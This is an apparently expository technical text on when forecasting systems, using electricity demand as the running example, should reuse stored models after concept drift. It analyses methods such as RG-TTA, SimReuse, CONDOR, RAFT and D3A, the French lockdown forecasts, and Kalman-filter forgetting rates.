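A change in volatility alone never adds a forecaster, because the third step checks only the mean. This suits point forecasts. But the distance includes the standard deviation, so a volatile week can still change which existing forecaster is used. The address ignores the order of the values, so the pool cannot separate two regimes with the same values and opposite rules, like those in the previous section.

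### Five checkpoints and a loss gate

RG-TTA keeps one live model and treats stored models as possible replacements. After each batch of 750 observations, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score between the new batch and each stored one, and take the checkpoint with the highest score, s.
2. If s is at least 0.75, run that checkpoint on the new batch and compare its loss with the live model's.
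3. If the checkpoint's loss is less than 0.70 times the live model's, load the checkpoint and its scaling settings.
4. Set the learning rate to 0.0003 × (1 + 0.67 × (1 − s)).
5. Update the output layer for 5 to 25 gradient steps, stopping early once the loss has improved by less than 0.5% in three consecutive steps.
6. Save the adapted model as a new checkpoint, delete the oldest if there are more than five, and issue the forecast.

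After loading a checkpoint, the method adapts it to the new batch before forecasting. The variant with elastic weight consolidation also makes the loaded parameters the new reference for its penalty. Otherwise the penalty would pull the model back towards the regime it has just left.

The fourth step sets the learning rate for every batch, whether or not the method loads a checkpoint. The rate is 0.0003 for a completely familiar batch and 0.0005 for a completely unfamiliar one. Because it depends on the similarity score, it has the same weakness. In the earlier example of two series with opposite coefficients, the score of 0.89 raises the learning rate by only 7%, even though the model has to reverse its rule.

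The sixth step can keep the method from trying older checkpoints. The newest checkpoint is always a copy of the live model, because the method saved it after the previous batch. Neighbouring batches tend to be alike, so this copy will often have the highest score. Its loss then equals the live model's, the comparison fails, and the method stops searching. Kumar and colleagues found that changing the loss threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made no difference to the average error. They attribute this to the similarity threshold, which removes most candidates first. Comparing the live model with its own copy would have the same effect, since the ratio of their losses is exactly 1. An operator could leave the newest checkpoint out of the search and run all the others on the new batch, which requires only four forward passes.

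### What the loss gate rejects

The rule in the third step is a loss gate. Its threshold applies to the total error, which includes noise that no model can remove. Suppose the unavoidable squared error is 1.0 and the live model's is 1.3. A perfect checkpoint has an error of 1.0, which is 1.0/1.3 = 0.77 of the live model's, so the gate rejects it even though loading it would remove all of the avoidable error.

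A perfect checkpoint passes the gate only if the live model's error exceeds 1/0.70 = 1.43 times the unavoidable error. If demand has daily noise of 1 GW, the live model must have a constant bias of more than about 0.65 GW. With noise of 3 GW, the bias must be more than about 2 GW, so the gate is stricter in absolute terms when the series is noisier.

Some strictness is reasonable because a single batch gives limited evidence. With daily noise of 1 GW, the formula in the previous section gives about 16/0.3 = 53 days of data to detect an avoidable error of 0.3, and a batch covers only 31 days. But a fixed ratio of 0.70 would still exclude the checkpoint after 53 days. The operator could instead compare the two models' errors day by day and load the checkpoint once its average error is clearly lower. Wrongly rejecting the checkpoint matters little if the live model can remove the avoidable error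 within a few gradient steps.

The gate can also accept a poor checkpoint when the live model is worse. If a new regime raises the live model's error to 6 and an unrelated checkpoint has an error of 4, the ratio is 0.67 and the checkpoint passes, even though its error is four times the unavoidable minimum. This does little harm if the checkpoint is then adapted, but a system that used it unchanged would treat a new regime as a known one.

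### Choosing before the segment arrives

SimReuse selects a model before any data from the new segment are available. It forecasts the segment's distribution and finds the most similar earlier segment. If that is the most recent segment, SimReuse trains a new model on it. Otherwise, it reuses the earlier segment's model without further training, so it also works with models that do not learn by gradient steps, such as random forests.

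Sometimes the matching segment has no model of its own. For example, if segment 5 reused the model from segment 2, and segment 9 later resembles segment 5, SimReuse trains a model on the data from segment 5 and uses it for segment 9. The operator must therefore keep the old data as well as the models.

If the return of an earlier regime is predictable, choosing the right checkpoint in advance would remove the one-batch delay at each return. In the hypothetical 36-month record, a checkpoint could then help in 15 months instead of 11, including the return that lasts only one month. One of SimReuse's two forecasting methods uses the last segment's distribution as the forecast for the next, so it is always one segment late when the regime changes. The other, exponential smoothing, can predict a regular seasonal change if it includes a seasonal term, but it cannot predict a factory closure.

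*An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* contrasts SimReuse with Matchmaker, an earlier system that picks a model for each data point as it arrives, which slows every prediction. This delay matters to services that must answer immediately, but an operator who forecasts demand once a day has time to check a candidate model's recent error, a check SimReuse does not make.

### Weighting all stored models

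CONDOR avoids choosing a single model. Its prediction is a weighted average over the pool, and after each outcome it updates the weight β of every model k:

new β_k = β_k × exp(−η × loss_k)

The constant η sets how fast the weights react. Suppose the pool holds 25 models with equal weights, the right one has a loss of 0.1 per observation, and the others have 0.5. For periods of 50 observations, the theory in Zhao and colleagues gives a recommended value of η = √(8 · ln 25/50) ≈ 0.72. The right model's weight then rises from 4% to one half after about 11 observations. CONDOR resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a model, so the right model takes about a fifth of each period to regain half the weight.

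For losses between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees that the total loss over m observations exceeds that of the best of N stored models by at most

√((m/2) · ln N)

With 25 models and 50 observations, this is 9.0, or 0.18 per observation, which is a weak guarantee. Over 750 observations it falls to 0.05 per observation. Squared forecast errors have no upper limit, so an operator would have to cap or rescale them for the guarantee to apply.

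Averaging forecasts can also fit conditions between two stored regimes. If the current ratio is 1.05, an equal-weight average of forecasts from models with ratios of 1.10 and 1.00 matches it, while using either model alone is off by 0.05.

CONDOR also uses the stored models to train new ones. It minimises

average loss on new data + μ · ‖w − w_p‖²

where w holds the new model's parameters and w_p is the weighted average of the stored parameters. In the example with one ratio, and with noon demand scaled to 1, the solution is w = (r + μ · w_p)/(1 + μ), where r is the ratio in the new data. If the stored average is 1.10, the new data show 1.00 and μ = 1, the new model has a ratio of 1.05. The penalty steadies the estimate when data are scarce and the stored models are right. But the formula averages the loss over the new observations, so their influence does not grow with their number, and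 the ratio stays at 1.05 however many arrive. The operator should therefore lower μ as the new regime continues.

Research on data streams has long used these ideas, and Zhao and colleagues describe several earlier classification methods. Dynamic weighted majority adds and removes weighted models as the data change. Learn++.NSE trains one classifier per batch and combines the classifiers. Temporal inductive transfer (TIX) feeds earlier models' predictions to a new model as additional inputs, and DTEL adapts the structure of old decision trees to new data.

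### What to delete

The *Continuous Evolution Pool* deletes a forecaster when its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made. This rule quickly removes forecasters created in response to a brief disturbance, but it also removes forecasters for regimes that return once a year. The table assumes one forecast per day and measures idle time in days.

| Regime, once a year | Forecasts made | Deleted after | Days until it returns | Smallest factor that keeps it |
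|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week holiday | 14 | 21 idle days | 351 | 25.1 |
| Three-month winter | 90 | 135 idle days | 275 | 3.1 |
| Five-month heating season | 150 | not deleted | 215 | 1.4 |

The pool deletes its winter forecaster in mid-July and has to learn winter again the next December. With the default factor of 1.5, an annual regime's forecaster survives its first absence only if the regime lasts at least 40% of the year. The pool therefore deletes models for rare conditions first, and these are the conditions for which the operator has the least data. *Continuous Evolution Pool* recommends a higher factor for annual seasons and suggests moving idle forecasters to disk instead of erasing them. In the paper's own test, the average error was only 0.4% higher without deletion.

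A limit on the number of models causes the same problem when entries accumulate quickly. RG-TTA's five checkpoints cover about five months of hourly data, or 39 days of data recorded every 15 minutes. CONDOR keeps the newest 25 models and adds one at least every 50 observations, so its store covers at most 1,250 observations, or 52 days of hourly data. In both systems, one long regime can fill the store with near-duplicates and push out the models from every other regime.

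However, a larger store can make forecasts worse. Kumar and colleagues tested limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints on two transformer series and two synthetic ones. The average squared error was almost the same with limits of 1 to 5, but 13.3% higher with 10 or 20. The whole increase came from the series built to recur, in which three regimes alternate. Its error rose by 57%, from 12,809 to 20,153, although a recurring series should have benefited from the additional memory. The results for 10 and 20 are identical because each run had at most ten batches, so neither limit caused any deletions.

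Kumar and colleagues blame old checkpoints that occasionally passed both thresholds. Checkpoints are tested on the batch that has just ended, so reloading one can make the next forecast worse if the regime then changes. A lower learning rate may also have contributed. Storing more batches can raise the highest similarity score but cannot reduce it, and a higher score lowers the learning rate, which slows adaptation. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

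With a single checkpoint, the average error was no higher than with five. That checkpoint is the copy of the live model, so loading it cannot change anything. Older checkpoints therefore brought no measurable benefit in this test. However, the average hardly reflects the two transformer series, whose squared errors in the paper's main experiments were about 54 and 18, too small to noticeably affect an average of more than 13,000.

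These results favour storing one checkpoint per regime over one per month. Zhao and colleagues mention that DTEL keeps the set of models that differ most from each other, rather than the newest ones. An operator could also replace an old checkpoint whenever a new one gives nearly the same forecasts, and delete nothing else while there is disk space.

### Keeping the data instead of the model

A batch of 750 hourly values takes up about 6 kB, far less than the network trained on it. Stored data also remain useful after the operator changes the network or adds an input, whereas old checkpoints may no longer be compatible. However, storing data can conflict with the privacy restrictions that the *Continuous Evolution Pool* was designed for, and the system needs extra computation each time it uses the data.

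SOLID, the 2023 method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts the forecaster separately for each forecast. It takes examples from a recent period and keeps those from a similar point in the main cycle, such as the same time of day. It then selects those whose input windows are closest to the current one and updates the output layer with a few gradient steps on them. These steps move the shared model only part of the way towards the current conditions, so the result is a compromise between the shared and separate models in the earlier calculation. But the recent period excludes last winter unless the operator extends it to more than a year.

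More recent methods retrieve past data without updating any parameters. RAFT, which Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) present in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, searches the training data for windows that resemble the current one and uses what followed them:

1. Subtract the last value of each window from the window and its continuation, so that only the shape relative to that value matters.
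2. Compute the correlation between the current window and every past one, and keep the m highest.
3. Average their continuations, with weights proportional to exp(correlation/0.1).
4. Combine this average with the current window in a linear layer, and add the last observed value back.

With correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%. RAFT repeats the search on versions of the series averaged over two and four time steps, to find longer patterns. Han and colleagues argue that this helps most with rare patterns, which are hard for a network to memorise.

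Correlation ignores the size of the fluctuations, and RAFT does not rescale the continuations. If demand currently varies by 5 GW around its average and the best-matching week has the same shape but varied by 10 GW, the retrieved continuation is twice as large as it should be. The linear layer uses the same weights for every forecast, so it cannot correct this case by case. An operator could divide each window and its continuation by the window's standard deviation before averaging, then multiply the result by the current window's standard deviation.

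Retrieval also depends on similar pasts having similar futures. Zhou and colleagues warn that it can fail on non-stationary data, where this may not hold. They note that earlier methods often handle this by giving retrieved data less weight when the evidence seems unreliable. Like a loss gate, this weighting limits the influence of doubtful matches, but it does so gradually instead of accepting or rejecting each match.

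Operators can also use retrieval with a large pretrained forecaster whose parameters they cannot change. According to *ECHO* (2026), several retrieval methods need access to the model's internal representations, which a commercial service may not provide. A simpler method adds the retrieved examples to the model's input, but this helps only if the model can use them. *ECHO* instead corrects the finished forecast, using similar past cases and the model's errors on them.

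## Responding to a sudden shift

Suppose the grid operator's forecast of 18:00 demand, normally accurate to about 1 GW, is suddenly 5 GW too high. The right response depends on the cause, which the operator can't tell from the first day's error alone. If a meter is faulty, the operator should leave the model unchanged and keep the bad readings out of it. If a factory has closed, as it did two years ago, a checkpoint from that time may fit. If conditions are new, no checkpoint will fit, and the model has to learn from new data.

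### A fault or a lasting change

*Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes a simple rule from an Amazon system that forecasts attendance, the share of scheduled hours that warehouse staff work. Each week, the system compares the new values with the previous week's forecast. It treats any value that differs by more than a set threshold as missing, and the network fills the gap itself. When one warehouse closed for a week and attendance fell to zero, the mean absolute error of later forecasts was 0.19 without the rule and 0.04 with it.

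The filter would also block a new regime, because the first values after a real change are as far from the forecast as temporary anomalies are. The system therefore stops filtering once a deviation exceeds a time limit, and staff flag longer faults by hand. With a seven-day limit, the filter keeps data from a week-long closure out of the model, but it also prevents the model from adapting to a lasting change for the first week.

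Stored models can help the operator tell sooner whether a sudden shift is real or a meter fault. If one of them forecasts the unusual values well, a fault is unlikely, because a broken meter would rarely reproduce the daily curve of an earlier regime. If none does, the operator can check a second meter or call the factory.

### How long detection takes

Let the model's daily errors have a mean of 0 before the shift, a mean of Δ after it, and a standard deviation of σ throughout. A betting test like the one described earlier shows how many days the operator needs. Each day, the operator multiplies the capital, initially 1, by the likelihood of that day's error e under the new mean, divided by its likelihood under the old one. For independent, normally distributed errors, this factor is

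exp((Δ · e − Δ²/2)/σ²)

Without a shift, the factor averages 1, so the capital ever reaches 1/δ with a probability of at most δ. After a shift, the logarithm of the capital grows by Δ²/(2σ²) a day on average. It reaches log(1/δ) after about

n = 2 · (σ²/Δ²) · log(1/δ)

days. The table uses σ = 1 GW and a noon demand of 50 GW, and rounds up to whole days.

| Ratio of evening to noon demand | Δ | Days if δ = 1% | Days if δ = 0.1% |
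|---|---|---|---|
| from 1.10 to 1.00 | 5 GW | 1 | 1 |
| from 1.10 to 1.06 | 2 GW | 3 | 4 |
| from 1.10 to 1.08 | 1 GW | 10 | 14 |
| from 1.10 to 1.09 | 0.5 GW | 37 | 56 |

Before rounding, a shift one tenth the size takes 100 times as long to detect, but cutting δ to a tenth lengthens the delay by only half. The earlier rule for comparing two models, n = 16σ²/b², has the same form but requires stronger evidence. The lower bound on the loss from detection also depends on the ratio σ²/Δ².

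In practice, the operator doesn't know the date of the shift, and a long quiet period could shrink the capital to almost nothing. The usual remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then come at least 1/δ days apart on average, so with δ = 1% the operator might have three or four a year. The size of the shift is also unknown, and betting on the wrong Δ delays detection.

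A checkpoint can help only after this detection delay, and the delay recurs when the regime ends. Suppose a factory closes for 14 days and the ratio falls to 1.08. If the live model stays at 1.10, its forecasts are off by 1 GW for 14 days. An operator who detects the change after ten days and loads a perfect checkpoint gets accurate forecasts for the other four. But when the factory reopens, the checkpoint's forecasts are off by 1 GW for the ten days it takes to detect that change too. Reuse then produces 20 days of errors instead of 14. Unless the operator knows when the regime will end, reuse is better than leaving the live model unchanged only if the regime lasts more than twice the detection delay.

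### When no checkpoint fits

In a new regime, the operator can adapt the live model faster, retrain on data from after the shift, or switch to a simple fallback forecast.

A model retrained too soon after a shift fits noise, but waiting keeps the old model in use for longer. In *When to Retrain after Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) compared retraining on 128, 512 and 2,048 observations after each detected shift. Of the three sizes, 512 gave a small neural network its lowest error on a simulated chemical plant but its highest on motion-capture data, so no single number suits every series.

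CALIPER estimates how much post-shift data is needed for retraining, without training the forecaster. After each new observation, it predicts that observation from earlier states since the shift, using a regression in which a state at distance r has the weight exp(−θr). A larger θ gives relatively more weight to the most similar states. CALIPER triggers retraining once there are enough similar states and the accumulated error never rises as θ increases. At that point, similar states in the new data tend to have similar successors, which suggests that the data contain a rule a model can learn. The resulting accuracy was close to or better than that achieved by retraining on the best fixed amount of data.

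Fujiwara and colleagues also compared retraining with continuous small updates. On the motion data, the small network had a squared error of about 7 with retraining and 413 with continuous updates. The large gap suggests that the updates were unstable, and a better learning rate might have closed much of it. For a Transformer, a larger type of network, the error was about 11 with retraining and 22 with continuous updates. On vehicle data, the Transformer did slightly better with continuous updates, with an error of 1.87 compared with 1.95 to 2.07 for retraining.

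A fallback forecast can be simple. In *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) forecast load by adding a typical daily profile to a linear regression's forecast of the deviation from that profile. In one version, each hourly value in the working-day profile moves 30% of the way towards the latest value every working day, and weekends and holidays have their own profile. They tested this by adding a permanent jump of 2 kW to the recorded demand of one consumer on a university campus. With this profile, the error was 0.61 times that of repeating last week's values, compared with 2.09 times with a fixed profile.

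The method was also more accurate than five more complex models, and it trained in less than a second, while they took 51 to 517 seconds. Its main assumption is that shifts change only the level of demand. The artificial shifts had exactly this form, which favoured the method, but it also did well on data from three Portuguese consumers with real shifts.

For recurring shifts, Heidrich and colleagues suggest restoring the old profile, but this would gain little. After a jump of size J, the profile is off by J on the first working day, 0.7J on the second, 0.49J on the third, and so on, for a total error of J/0.3 ≈ 3.3J. Restoring the right profile after the first day would reduce that total by at most 2.3J. The fast profile does need protection from faults, because one day of readings 10 GW too low lowers the next forecast by 3 GW.

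### Detect-then-adapt methods

Detect-then-adapt methods keep routine updates small and make a large one only after an alarm. An influential example is D3A, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*. It compares the mean μ̃ of the most recent losses with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all |B| losses since the last reset:

z = (μ̃ − μ)/(σ/√|B|)

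When z exceeds a threshold, D3A tunes the whole model on recent examples and on older examples with added random noise. The noise is meant to narrow the gap between old and new inputs. With delayed feedback, D3A lowered the squared error of three forecasters by 22 to 33%. This improvement cannot all be attributed to the threshold, because the published pseudocode also runs the same tuning at fixed intervals.

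The formula also produces too many false alarms. The average of 100 recent losses varies by about σ/√100, but the formula divides by σ/√|B|. If |B| is 900 and the losses are independent, a threshold of 2 would trigger an alarm at about a quarter of the checks even when there is no shift, instead of at about 2%. The formula should divide by the standard error of the recent average.

Some detectors can miss a sudden shift. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) forecast the load on 301 machines in an Alibaba data centre and multiplied the data by 1.5 halfway through the test. Two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM, never raised an alarm, and a third, Page–Hinkley, raised one. An operator can test a detector for this fault by adding an artificial shift to past data.

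AdaptLSTM itself takes one gradient step whenever the average recent error exceeds the average on validation data:

| Updates in 301 steps | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1776 |
| 43, on a fixed schedule | 0.1695 |
| 42, after alarms | 0.1674 |
| At every step | 0.1641 |

The fixed schedule achieved about four fifths of the alarms' improvement. The alarm threshold is set at the validation average, so the recent average would exceed it about half the time even without a shift.

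*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly retraining with retraining after detected changes, using forecasts of processor and memory use on the bank ING's servers. Accuracy was again similar in most of the 16 series, so retraining only after alarms could save computation, but monthly retraining was better when the data changed rapidly. The detector compares features such as variance and autocorrelation, and ignores forecast errors. After each alarm, it pauses to collect a new reference window and would miss a second shift during that time.

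Alarms based on forecast errors are delayed until the true values arrive. PROCEED, presented in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024), avoids this delay by using the newest input to estimate how far conditions have moved since the latest complete training examples, then adjusting the model before forecasting. Li and colleagues extend this approach by comparing separate components of the data instead of one overall summary. Because such methods compare inputs, they miss a change in the relationship between inputs and future values until it affects the inputs.

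### A trend break and a shock in simulated data

Kumar and colleagues tested RG-TTA on a synthetic series whose trend reverses once and on another with a sudden shock followed by recovery. They compared six update methods, three of which use similarity to earlier regimes, across four networks and four horizons. One or another of these three had the lowest error in 14 of the 16 network-horizon combinations for the trend reversal and in 13 for the shock.

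RG-TTA loaded no checkpoint on any synthetic series, so reuse cannot explain its success there. (One sentence in the paper contradicts this count by reporting harm from checkpoints on a synthetic series with changing volatility.) The trend-break series had no earlier regime to return to. A pre-shock checkpoint might have fitted after the shock, but none passed the loss gate. The live model changes so little with each batch that it may never have moved far enough from its earlier state for a checkpoint to be much better.

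The gains came from how the method adapts. In a separate test on the shock series with a small recurrent network, stopping the updates early lowered the squared error by 14.8% compared with a fixed 20 steps. Making the learning rate depend strongly on similarity lowered the error by 31% compared with no dependence. But the stronger dependence also raises the learning rate on every batch that is not a perfect match, so a higher fixed rate might have helped too.

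The win rates also don't measure the size of the gains, which can be small. Across the paper's five "shock" series, RG-TTA's average error was only 1.5% below that of plain adaptation, although the series with the largest values dominate this average.

### French electricity demand in the lockdowns

The first French lockdown, in March 2020, had no precedent in the French data, but Italy had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues started from a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other inputs. They trained it on data up to August 2019 and tested several ways of adapting it. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of demand.

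| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, without the date of the break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, with the date of the break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
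| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The lockdown ended on 11 May, so the last column covers about equal periods during and after it. All the forecasts used observed temperatures, so errors in real day-ahead forecasts would have been somewhat higher.

The Kalman filter corrects the weight of each effect after every observation. In the simplest case, with one weight and an input of 1, the correction is P/(P + σ²) times the forecast error, where P is the uncertainty (variance) of the weight and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 1, the correction is 1% of the forecast error if P = 0.01 and 50% if P = 1. Obst and colleagues raised P on 16 March, when behaviour had already begun to change. In a version of the filter that otherwise adapts very slowly, this alone cut the first month's error from 4.81% to 2.79%, so a public announcement can replace statistical detection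 of the shift.

They fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand up to the latest available date, then scaled the change in its coefficients for the difference in demand between the countries and added it to the French model. Over the first two days, the root mean squared error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the original model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the known date. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the error was about twice the original model's. Further tuning on French data removed this problem and gave errors of 2.81% and 1.72%, close to those from French data alone. The Italian data was most useful before French data became available.

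The Saturday forecast used the resemblance between lockdown weekdays and Saturdays, a partial precedent within France. It was the least accurate forecast in the first month, yet including it lowered the error of the combination from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled out. But it was chosen with the benefit of hindsight, since an operator would have needed a few days to notice the resemblance.

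Later work gave models more direct information about the lockdown. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), models with data on people's mobility did better than models with electricity prices or case numbers. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) forecast French national demand until September 2020 from data including regional demand, mobility and government restrictions. Once a model has learned the effect of such inputs, it may be able to cover several lockdowns without a checkpoint. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) extended the Kalman approach by estimating the variances along with the weights, and won a contest in forecasting demand after the start of the pandemic.

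France had already been through a lockdown in spring 2020 when it entered a second at the end of October, but electricity demand did not repeat the spring pattern. According to RTE's *Le mensuel de l'électricité novembre 2020* (2021), a monthly review by the French grid operator, industrial activity fell less than in spring. In the first weeks, demand from railways fell by 20 to 30% and demand from large industry by 3 to 6%. RTE's *Le mensuel de l'électricité décembre 2020* (2021) reports that weather-corrected national demand was down 3% in December, as in the preceding months. In an interview with the news site Gomet about the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region, an RTE official put the fall in the first quarter of 2021 at only 2%.

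These figures measure demand rather than forecast errors, so they cannot show how accurately a model saved in April 2020 would have forecast demand in November. That model was trained on a deeper fall in activity and might well have forecast too little demand. Adding it to a weighted combination of models would have been safer than switching to it entirely, because the combination could have reduced its weight as its errors accumulated.

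## Continuous drift without return

Suppose the ratio of 18:00 to noon demand changes a little every day and never settles. The operator can save a copy of the model each month, but no copy belongs to a lasting regime. In the standard mathematical model of such drift, a well-tuned live model is expected to forecast at least as well as any saved one, even when the ratio happens to return to an earlier value.

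### A mean that follows a random walk

Let the mean μ take an independent random step each day, and let each observation y add noise:

- μ_t = μ_{t−1} + step, with step variance q = 0.01
- y_t = μ_t + noise, with noise variance 1

The best running estimate comes from the Kalman filter described earlier. Let the gain K be the fraction of each forecast error by which it corrects its estimate, and P the error variance of its forecast of the next mean. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the values at which the filter settles:

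K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + q

Together these give K² + qK − q = 0, so K is 0.095 and P is 0.105. *FILT3R* (2026), which applies the same recursion to 3D reconstruction from video, proves that the variance always converges to a single positive value. In this steady state, the estimate is an exponentially weighted average, with 9.5% of the weight on the newest observation and the rest on the previous estimate.

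Suppose another estimate was equally accurate when it was saved 100 steps ago. Each step of drift in the mean since then has added 0.01 to its error variance, which is now 0.105 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.105. Observation noise adds 1 to the expected squared error of both estimates, giving 1.105 for the live estimate and 2.105 for the saved one.

The saved estimate adds nothing even if the level has returned, because the filter has already used every observation behind it and given each one the right weight. Let D be the known difference between the saved and live estimates. Given all the data so far, the expected squared error is 0.105 for the live estimate and 0.105 + D² for the saved one. The saved estimate is closer to the true mean about 18% of the time, but the operator cannot tell from the data when this happens. Averaging the two with weight w on the saved estimate also raises the expected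 squared error, to 0.105 + w²D². Since D² averages 1 after 100 steps, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.115 on average.

When regimes recur, the series is likely to return to an old level. If demand has only ever settled at 50 or 55 GW and recent data give an estimate of 54.6 GW, the true level is probably 55 GW. In a random walk, however, an old level is no more likely than the values next to it. The gains in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* depend on having far fewer levels than changes, but a random walk moves to a new level at every step.

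This argument assumes that the live model is well tuned. If it adapts too slowly, an old checkpoint may well be closer to the current level, but the operator could also fix the lag by making the live model adapt faster.

### Returns in one dimension and in many

A single drifting number repeatedly comes back close to its earlier values. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a grid is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more. In three dimensions, the probability of ever returning is about 34%.

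A forecaster usually has many more than three parameters. In the example, each parameter's change after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a parameter is then within 0.1 of its old value is about 8%. For three parameters at once it is about 0.05%, and for ten it is about one in a hundred billion. These figures assume that the parameters drift independently. If one cause, such as the spread of heat pumps, moves many of them together, returns to old values are more common.

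A similarity score based on few statistics can match current data to an earlier regime even when the model's best parameters have not returned to their earlier values. *Continuous Evolution Pool*, for example, identifies a regime by only its mean and standard deviation, and both can easily drift back to old values while the rest of the rule that generates the data keeps changing.

### How fast to forget

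In practice the operator does not know the step variance and has to choose how fast to forget. With a constant gain K, the error variance of the forecast mean is

K/(2 − K) + q/(K(2 − K))

The first term comes from observation noise and the second from drift. With q = 0.01, the values are:

| Gain K | Approximate memory, in steps | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
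| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.095 | 11 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.347 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |

The best gain is roughly the square root of the ratio of step variance to noise variance, so it doubles if the step variance quadruples. A gain that is off by a factor of two raises the error by 20 to 30%, and one off by a factor of ten multiplies the error by five to ten. In a neural network, the learning rate plays a similar role to the gain.

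A plain average of the latest n observations has the same trade-off. Its error variance is 1/n + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n), which reaches a minimum of 0.121 at about n = 17, slightly worse than with gradual forgetting. A window of 100 observations gives 0.348.

Several methods use the data to choose how much recent history to include. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) bounds the error for a window of r observations by the sum of a statistical term, which shrinks as 1/√r, and the largest change within the window. Its algorithm does not require the rate of drift as an input, and its error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with the shorter ones inside it and selects the longest window in which the shift is still negligible. Under continuous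 drift, every window contains some change, so this kind of test can only find the length at which the change becomes detectable above the noise.

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) runs models with different forgetting factors side by side and weights them by their realised losses, which avoids having to choose a single memory length. A forgetting factor λ multiplies the weight of every past observation at each step, so the best value in the example is 1 − 0.095 = 0.905.

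### A weather test that lasted 57 days

Kumar and colleagues found one real dataset, of weather data, on which RG-TTA did worse than plain adaptation. Its average squared error was 145.21, which is 4.5% higher than the 138.99 with plain adaptation. Adding regime guidance to two other update methods also raised their error, by 2.5% and 6.7%. On the batches where RG-TTA loaded a checkpoint, its error was 47% higher than with plain adaptation. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to gradual seasonal drift that never revisits past regimes.

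The 47% figure is based on only about 19 batches. RG-TTA loaded a checkpoint on 4% of the 480 weather batches, which are the same ten batches repeated in 48 runs. If the errors on these 19 were otherwise typical, they would raise the average by only about 2%. More than half of the gap would then come from the other parts of the method, which set the learning rate and the number of gradient steps.

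The test was also too short to support the explanation. It used 720 rows for initial training and at most ten batches of 750, for a maximum of 8,220 rows, or 57 days at one row every ten minutes. A model saved in one winter could not be tested in the next, so the test provides no evidence about annual recurrence. Using the whole dataset would not have helped. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) gives its length as 52,696 rows, or 366 days.

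The test suggests that a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier forecasts the next few days of weather poorly. Each batch covers 5.2 days, so the weather that the checkpoint matched may have passed by the time it makes its forecast.

*Continuous Evolution Pool* used a longer weather record, four years of hourly dew points in the United States. The first year was used for training, leaving three years in which seasons could return. Across seven networks, the pool changed the average error by between −0.35% and +1.44%. But this was also a weak test of reuse, because the reported model sizes suggest that the pool held only one forecaster at the 30-hour horizon and two at 60 hours.

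### Do exchange rates have regimes?

The same two papers draw different conclusions about exchange rates from one dataset of 7,588 daily values. Kumar and colleagues describe the rates as random walks and conclude that regime guidance neither helps nor hurts, because all six update methods had an average squared error of 0.01. *Continuous Evolution Pool* describes recurring drift as most pronounced in this dataset and reports that its pool lowered the error by 0.5 to 24%.

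The finding of no difference comes from rounding. A reported error of 0.01 can mean anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which is enough to hide a 24% reduction. In other results from Kumar and colleagues, however, one or another of the three regime-guided methods had the lowest error in 81% of the exchange-rate experiments, compared with the 50% expected if all the methods were equally good. On the roughly 16 of 432 batches where RG-TTA loaded a checkpoint, its error was 16.7% lower than that of plain adaptation.

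The pool's gain depends heavily on the network. The table gives the squared error averaged over horizons of 30 and 60 days.

| Network | Without the pool | With the pool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 0.295 | 0.294 | −0.5% |
| TimeMixer | 0.356 | 0.342 | −4.0% |
| PatchTST | 0.371 | 0.350 | −5.6% |
| iTransformer | 0.385 | 0.367 | −4.7% |
| DLinear | 0.408 | 0.377 | −7.4% |
| TimesNet | 0.422 | 0.394 | −6.6% |
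| TCN | 0.542 | 0.412 | −23.9% |

In general, the worse the network did on its own, the more the pool helped. SegRNN without the pool was more accurate than any of the other six networks with it, so an operator would gain more by changing the network than by adding a pool.

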